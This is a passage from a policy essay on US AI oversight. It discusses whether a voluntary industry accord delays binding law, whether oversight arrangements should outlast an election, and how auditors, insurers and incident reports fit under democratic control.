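The danger of delay depends on whether a law could otherwise pass. Federal AI bills had already stalled in 2026 for other reasons, so the accord probably delayed little. That could change in January 2027, when a new Congress more interested in AI rules takes office. The White House has considered turning the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Supporters of voluntary measures can reduce the danger by publishing missed deadlines and by asking signers to back a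 law with the same duties, since a refusal would indicate how a company sees its promise.

### Whether oversight should survive an election

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump repealed it the day he took office. His voters could fairly object to an arrangement meant to preserve similar duties, because they didn't elect the auditors, the insurers or California's attorney general. Even OpenAI accepts the principle behind this objection. In June 2026 Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said safety frameworks should "continue to be developed through democratic institutions", according to Fortune (2026).

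Much of the design has democratic authority. Elected legislators passed the state laws, Congress gave the FTC its powers, and ordinary citizens serve on juries. Private contracts mainly bind companies that chose to sign them. Congress's failure to pass an AI law isn't a decision for or against AI oversight.

A mechanism built to survive deadlock could outlast its public support. A majority can in principle end any of these mechanisms by passing a federal law, but the obstacles that block an AI safety law would also block a repeal. Both generally need the votes of 60 senators and the president's signature.

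Designers can limit this problem by protecting some oversight functions more than others. Voters of every party need to know what AI systems are doing, so there is a good case for making incident reports and published audits very hard to stop. Which risks the public should accept is a political choice. If an insurer or a private certifier gained the power to keep a product off the market, elected officials should therefore be able to overrule it, provided they publicly give their reasons.
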